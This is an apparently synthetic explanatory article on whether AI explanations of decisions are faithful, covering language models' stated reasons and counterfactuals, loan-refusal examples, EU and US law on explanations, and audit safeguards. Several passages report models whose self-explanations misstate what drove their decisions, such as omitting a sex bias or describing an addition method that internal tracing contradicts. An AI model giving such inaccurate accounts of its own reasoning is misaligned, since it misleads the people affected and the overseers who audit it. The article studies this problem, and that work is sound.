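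Reported reasons were about as stable as choices, after a rough correction for chance agreement. When the researchers reran a problem with the options or attributes in a different order, two runs agreed on the choice 73% of the time and on the reason 62% of the time. Random answers would agree on the choice half the time, since there were two options, and on the reason a quarter of the time, since there were four attributes.

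In a hospital version of the task, making the options equal on one attribute also changed the stated reason more readily than it changed the choice. Even a perfectly faithful model could show this pattern. If two drugs become equally safe, safety can no longer be the reason to prefer one, but the same drug may still be better for other reasons.

The 314 cases in which the model's stated reason differed from the one inferred by regression provide more convincing evidence. Removing the inferred attribute from the description changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the stated one changed it 36.0% of the time. The regression was therefore a better guide to what mattered than the model's own report. Random variation does not easily explain this difference, because it should affect both kinds of removal. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models act as if they had consistent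 priorities but can only partly report them.

### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

A model can also state what would have changed its decision, and researchers can check the claim by running the model on the altered case. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactual reasoning.

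Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured whether the change a model proposed reversed its decision and whether it was larger than necessary. They described people or houses using two to four features and ran seven models on every combination of feature values. The income task, for example, combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education. This let them find the smallest change that would reverse each decision.

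When the researchers asked for a counterfactual, the change the models proposed nearly always worked but was usually much too large. Asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On income prediction, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

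Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant but would have approved her with an income of at least £45,000. Telling her that she would have received the loan with an income of £1 million is true but useless to her. If the explanation instead gives a figure of £32,000, it sounds helpful, and she might act on it even though it is false.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for these failures. The model they examined failed consistently, with 91.4% of its failed changes still failing under all 50 rewordings of the task. Some models could also compare the sizes of changes perfectly. But none of 30 reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1 70B included an attempt to predict the model's own answer, and the texts treated the decision as if it belonged to another system. Instructing the model to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

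*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* by Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models could edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own judgements. Larger models did better, with the share of successful edits rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between success and a model's general ability, but the tasks differ. A model can reverse its verdict on a film by replacing "terrible" with "great", without having to locate a threshold.

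Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the important words before editing. The edits became smaller. They were more plausible as explanations, because they were closer to the evidence people had marked as relevant, but less faithful, because they reversed the model's judgement less often.

### High average scores and omitted factors

The same explanations can improve observers' predictions overall and still omit a bias that experiments reveal by changing one attribute. Imagine 1,000 pairs of loan applications. In 950 of them, the lender's model decides on finances alone, and its explanations describe this well. In the other 50, the paired applications differ only in the applicant's sex, which reverses the decision, but the explanations never mention it. Observers who read them wrongly expect the same decision for both applications in all 50 pairs.

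| Pairs | Number | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances decide | 950 | 665 | 798 |
| Sex reverses the decision | 50 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 798 |

The normalised gain is 98/300, or about 0.33, which is close to the best scores in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Yet the model omitted the applicant's sex in every case where sex changed the decision. The 5% figure is invented, but Arcuschin and colleagues found unverbalised biases that shifted loan approvals by a similar amount, 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

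Scores fall when the questions focus on social attributes. Besides the moral dilemmas, the researchers tested questions written to reveal stereotypes, such as whether the professor or the truck driver is incompetent. The gain on these questions was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both on the main datasets. The researchers acknowledge that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. Someone worried about sex discrimination would need a separate score for pairs that differ only in sex.

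### Prediction and faithfulness

A faithful explanation, such as a full list of a model's parameters, can still fail to help an observer predict the model's answers. The observer may also need to know what the model has learned about the world. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* borrows an example in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. The observer then has to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, so a wrong prediction wouldn't show that the explanation was unfaithful.

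A false explanation can also predict well. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added two numbers by carrying the one, but internal tracing pointed to a different method. An observer who believed this explanation would still predict the model's answers to similar sums correctly, because both methods give the right total.

Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone at certain postcodes, where most people have low incomes, and cites low income each time. That explanation is a rationalisation, but it would predict most of the model's decisions. Changing only an applicant's postcode would expose it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses cases from existing datasets, partly to avoid implausible combinations such as an executive on a very low salary. But if few low earners live outside the refused postcodes and few high earners live inside them, the cases that would expose the lender's explanation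 will be rare in such datasets and will hardly affect the average result.

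## What auditors, courts and applicants can rely on

A lender that refuses an applicant usually writes the explanation itself. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where the person explaining and the person asking want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A company that develops a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it gains nothing by misleading them. A bank that refuses a loan has an incentive to give an explanation the applicant can't contest, because she might otherwise use it to accuse the bank of discrimination. Job applications, university admissions and bail decisions can create the same conflict.

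Bordt and colleagues argue that nobody can require a bank to give the true reason for a complicated model's decision, because there is no single true reason. They conclude that an examiner with access to the model should test it and ignore the bank's explanation.

### Opposed interests and missing reasons

The claim about conflicting interests fits disputes over discrimination well. Bordt and colleagues add that an expert who advises the same people for years loses their trust if her explanations turn out to be false, whereas most applicants get only one letter. The claim fits less well when an applicant wants to know how to qualify. Lenders profit from loans that people repay, so this lender gains if the applicant clears her missed payments and applies again. The lender can therefore be candid about missed payments in a letter that evades the question of postcodes.

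Bordt and colleagues compare two explanations of a decision to two ways of clustering the same data, where asking which is "more correct" makes no sense. The comparison holds when both explanations are accurate, but rerunning the model can still refute an inaccurate one. Bordt and colleagues accept such consistency checks and call explanations incontestable only "to a certain degree".

They also point out that an explanation can include only what is in the data. If smoking causes a disease and the records contain age but not smoking, an explanation of the model's diagnosis may include age but can't include smoking. Similarly, if people in one district default because a factory closed, a faithful explanation of the lender's model's decision can include their postcode but not the closure, so it would leave out why people there default.

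### Testing the model directly

An examiner must be able to run the model on applications of her choice even to check whether an explanation has anything to do with the decisions. Bordt and colleagues argue that with that access she can look for discrimination directly, for example by comparing groups' approval rates on data she has selected. They think this holds even if the lender discloses its code and training data. The code would show whether the lender used an explanation method with sensible settings, but not which of several sensible settings was correct.

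An examiner can learn a lot about a decision based on an ordinary loan form without the lender's explanation. If the form has twenty entries and each could take five other values, there are 100 ways to change one entry, 4,750 ways to change two and 142,500 ways to change three. A computer can run the model on all of these for one applicant. A language model that reads free text is harder to test because there is no complete list of possible changes, and the examiner may be able to use its stated reasons to choose which ones to try.

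An explanation is useful even when an examiner can query the model, because it commits the lender to a claim. If the lender's letter denies that the postcode mattered and a rerun shows that it did, the examiner has evidence that the lender made a false statement, as well as evidence that the model used the postcode. Bordt and colleagues therefore go too far in calling explanations useless once an examiner can query the model.

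Direct testing has limits too. Earlier demonstrations showed that a company can give auditors a different model from the one it uses on the public, or build a model that behaves differently on unrealistic applications. Bordt and colleagues don't claim that queries can settle every legal question, and they warn that even full disclosure may not help an examiner who lacks the staff to retrain a large team's system.

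The applicant can't even run the model. A comparison of approval rates might show that the lender treats women worse than men, but she wouldn't learn from it why she was refused or what she could change. Bordt and colleagues themselves list contesting a decision and doing better next time among the purposes of explanation. An independent examiner could serve both purposes by rerunning her application with changes and giving her the results, so that the lender no longer chooses the reasons she receives.

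### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such a decision, the person affected can ask for human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Bordt and colleagues note that the right "to obtain an explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that lacks the legal force of the articles.

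The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified Article 15 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles" clearly enough for people to understand which of their data it used. If the company believes that this information includes a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the competing interests.

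These rules can apply to the company that calculates a score as well as the one that acts on it. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that under an earlier ruling, SCHUFA, Article 22 covers a credit score when another company "draws strongly" on it.

A lender can describe the procedure and data it used to refuse an applicant even if the refusal has several true explanations. The description needs to be accurate, because the applicant can't effectively challenge the decision if she has a false account of it.

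Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, also entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. "Main elements" is plural and the article gives no method for ranking them, so the right doesn't depend on a decision having a single reason either.

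It is less clear when people can use this right. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable, and lawmakers did not postpone Article 86 that summer. But the amending text from the Council of the European Union (2026) delays until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit and hiring systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. An applicant refused on the basis of an older model's output may therefore have to wait even longer.

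In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on applying this duty to modern models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered complex algorithms, and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covered artificial intelligence and the proper use of the bureau's sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The circulars were guidance, so the duty remains, but lenders have less official help in applying it to complex models.

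The US rule allows several reasons, but "principal" implies that some matter more than others. Comparisons of explanation methods show that the ranking can depend on the method and its baseline, neither of which the model determines. The rule can still exclude an input that had no influence on the refusal, because no sensible ranking would make it a principal reason.

### Reasons that lead to a different decision

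An applicant who acts on a true principal reason may still be refused again. For example, the applicant whose estimated risk was 0.46 applied to a lender that refused everyone above 0.30. Her SHAP shares were +0.15 for income and +0.09 for missed payments. If correcting either entry removes exactly its share and affects nothing else, a higher income alone lowers her risk to 0.31 and a clean payment record alone lowers it to 0.37, so neither is enough. Together they lower it to 0.22, and the lender approves her.

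*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied this problem using language models that explained refusals under written rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to bar them. Gemma-4-12B correctly cited the assets, but if the family reduced their assets and applied again, they would still be ineligible because of the home.

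Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the person still asks for the same thing. Let $R_1,\dots,R_k$ be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, leaving aside what the person is asking for. If $\Delta$ is the set of changeable facts that the explanation cites, it is recourse-valid exactly when

$$\Delta\cap R_i\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every } i.$$

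If an explanation cites nothing from a set of facts that guarantees a refusal, an applicant can change everything it cites and still be refused. When a lender refuses people for either a low income or a listed postcode, and an applicant has both, the sets are {income} and {postcode}. A letter that cites only her income is true but not recourse-valid, because she would still be refused for her postcode if her income rose. Philosophers can accept several answers about what caused an overdetermined outcome like this one, but the only useful answer about what she would need to change is both her income and her postcode.

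The study tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, which covered either access to computer systems or US benefits. When a refusal had several reasons, the five strongest commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations in 92% to 99% of cases, while the smallest open models did so in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the strongest models' average fell to 84%.

Checking whether an explanation cited a correct reason didn't help identify which explanations an applicant could successfully act on. This check scored 0.49 on refusals with several reasons, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Language models did little better when Arunkumar asked them to judge whether the reasons were correct. When he asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67.

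The measure is lenient, because it counts an explanation as recourse-valid if some change to the cited facts would lead to approval, even a change the explanation doesn't suggest. In a stricter test, Arunkumar asked three smaller models what the person should change and applied their advice exactly, which led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases. Asking for every rule that had caused the refusal increased the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models with the most room to improve. The best remedy was to compute all the reasons from the rules and give them to the model, which raised the average for the three smaller models to 95%.

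Sometimes no advice can help an applicant. In the benefit systems, facts that applicants couldn't reasonably change were enough for a refusal in 45% to 86% of the cases with several reasons. These figures count every possible combination of facts once, so they aren't shares of real applicants. In such cases, it would be honest to tell the applicant that nothing she could reasonably change would make her eligible. Arunkumar didn't measure whether the models do this.

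### Deciding when several accounts remain

An applicant who wants recourse needs to know every obstacle, but a court may be able to decide a case without choosing between rival explanations. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, develop this idea for institutions that infer hidden qualities in people. Let $x$ stand for everything observed, including outcomes, and $h$ for a hidden quality such as diligence. An account of how the two are related gives a probability $q(h\mid x)$ for each value of the hidden quality. These probabilities add up to 1, so summing over the hidden quality leaves the distribution of the observations, $p(x)$, unchanged:

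$$\sum_h p(x)\,q(h\mid x)=p(x)\sum_h q(h\mid x)=p(x).$$

Every choice of $q$ predicts the same observations. More data of the same kind can't help us choose between the accounts, because they differ only in what nobody has observed. We therefore can't use accuracy to confirm an account of the hidden quality.

Suppose an employer's model correctly predicts that 60% of low-scoring applicants would leave within a year. That prediction is equally accurate whether they would leave because they lack diligence or because they have long commutes. Publishing the model's code wouldn't show why they would leave, since the code only shows how the model calculates the score.

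Mukundan and colleagues recommend asking whether the proposed action is justified under each credible account. Offering flexible hours might be reasonable whether low-scoring applicants lack diligence or live far away. Rejecting someone for poor character makes sense only if low-scoring applicants lack diligence, so the employer can't defend the rejection by simply choosing that account.

We can extend this to the reasons behind a model's decision, although Mukundan and colleagues mainly discuss the people and processes that the data describe. Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan, and the evidence fits two accounts: the model relied on missed payments, or it relied on a postcode that stands in for race. If the refusal would be lawful only under the first account, the court can't simply accept the one the lender prefers. It can order more tests, which are often possible for a model even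 when they wouldn't be for a person's diligence. If both accounts involve only missed payments and differ about the steps inside the network, the court may not need to choose.

This approach needs a limit on which accounts count as credible, because the equation allows any $q$ and someone can always invent an account under which the action would be wrong. Mukundan and colleagues leave that limit to experts in the field and require the institution to justify the assumptions that rule out alternatives. They propose a document called a Validity Case, which sets out the claim, the evidence for it, the uses it permits, the people who must answer a challenge and the changes that require a new assessment. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether such documents improve decisions.

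A related paper, *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), argues that language models should get credit only for the strongest claim the evidence supports. Wang considers models that account for human decisions, and distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving plausible reasons for it and explaining it. In Wang's view, researchers who claim an explanation must specify what it is supposed to identify, such as the facts a person paid attention to. They must also show that a weaker system, such as one that predicts the choice and then writes a sensible story about it, would fail the same test.

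The same standard would be useful for a lender's letters. Readers' approval would support only the claim that the letters are plausible. If the letters helped readers predict other decisions, the lender could claim that too, but only after comparing them with letters from a model with no access to the lender's system. This comparison is needed because, in the prediction experiments, explanations borrowed from other models helped observers almost as much as a model's own. To claim that low income caused a particular refusal, the lender would need evidence about that refusal, such as a rerun in which a higher income led to approval.

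### What different safeguards can detect

The main practical options reveal different problems, so an auditor may need more than one.

| Safeguard | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the model with changed entries | False claims about what would change a decision, and unequal treatment of groups | Factors nobody tests, or a different model used on the public |
| Using a model simple enough to read | Every input and rule, including a list of postcodes | What an input stands in for, and why the lender chose this model |
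| Reporting a set of explanations with their uncertainty | Reasons that depend on random sampling or on the chosen settings | Explanations left out of the set |
| Running the explanation method on a randomly trained model | Patterns that appear even when a model has learned nothing useful | Unfair rules that the real model has learned |

Rudin argues for models that people can read because such a model is its own exact explanation. The loss of accuracy that critics worry about was small in experiments by Bordt and colleagues. On German loan data, a model made of many decision trees classified 76% of applicants correctly and a logistic regression 74%. On diabetes records, a random forest scored 74% and a linear regression 71%. The loan data covered only 1,000 people, so the two-point gap could be due to chance. Results on tables like these are a poor guide to photographs or free text, where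 readable models are harder to build.

A simple model may also allow simpler advice. Using breast cancer records, Bordt and colleagues found many single changes that would reverse a linear regression's prediction, but none that would reverse the prediction of a random forest with a similar error rate.

Readable models don't remove the conflict of interest. A lender could search for a short list of rules that disadvantages one group through innocent-looking inputs, much as fairwashing involves searching for a flattering surrogate. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested such models in adversarial settings. Every set of rules in Arunkumar's study was readable, and the language models still wrote explanations that would have led people to be refused again. Publishing the rules would at least let an applicant or her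 adviser check the letter against them.

Reporting uncertainty would have helped Alice, the applicant whose two SHAP runs gave different top reasons, by showing that the order of the reasons was unstable. It wouldn't settle which population to compare her with. A lender could report scores for several populations, but it should commit to its methods and settings before it sees the results, as with counterfactuals.

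Bordt and colleagues also show why it is useful to compare a model's explanations with those of a model trained on random labels. They trained one classifier on the breast cancer records and another on the same records with randomly assigned diagnoses. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about the disease. This doesn't show that SHAP failed, because the scores may have described both classifiers correctly. The comparison can't establish that a model is fair, because a lender's model that had learned to refuse everyone at certain postcodes could have very different explanations from a randomly trained one.
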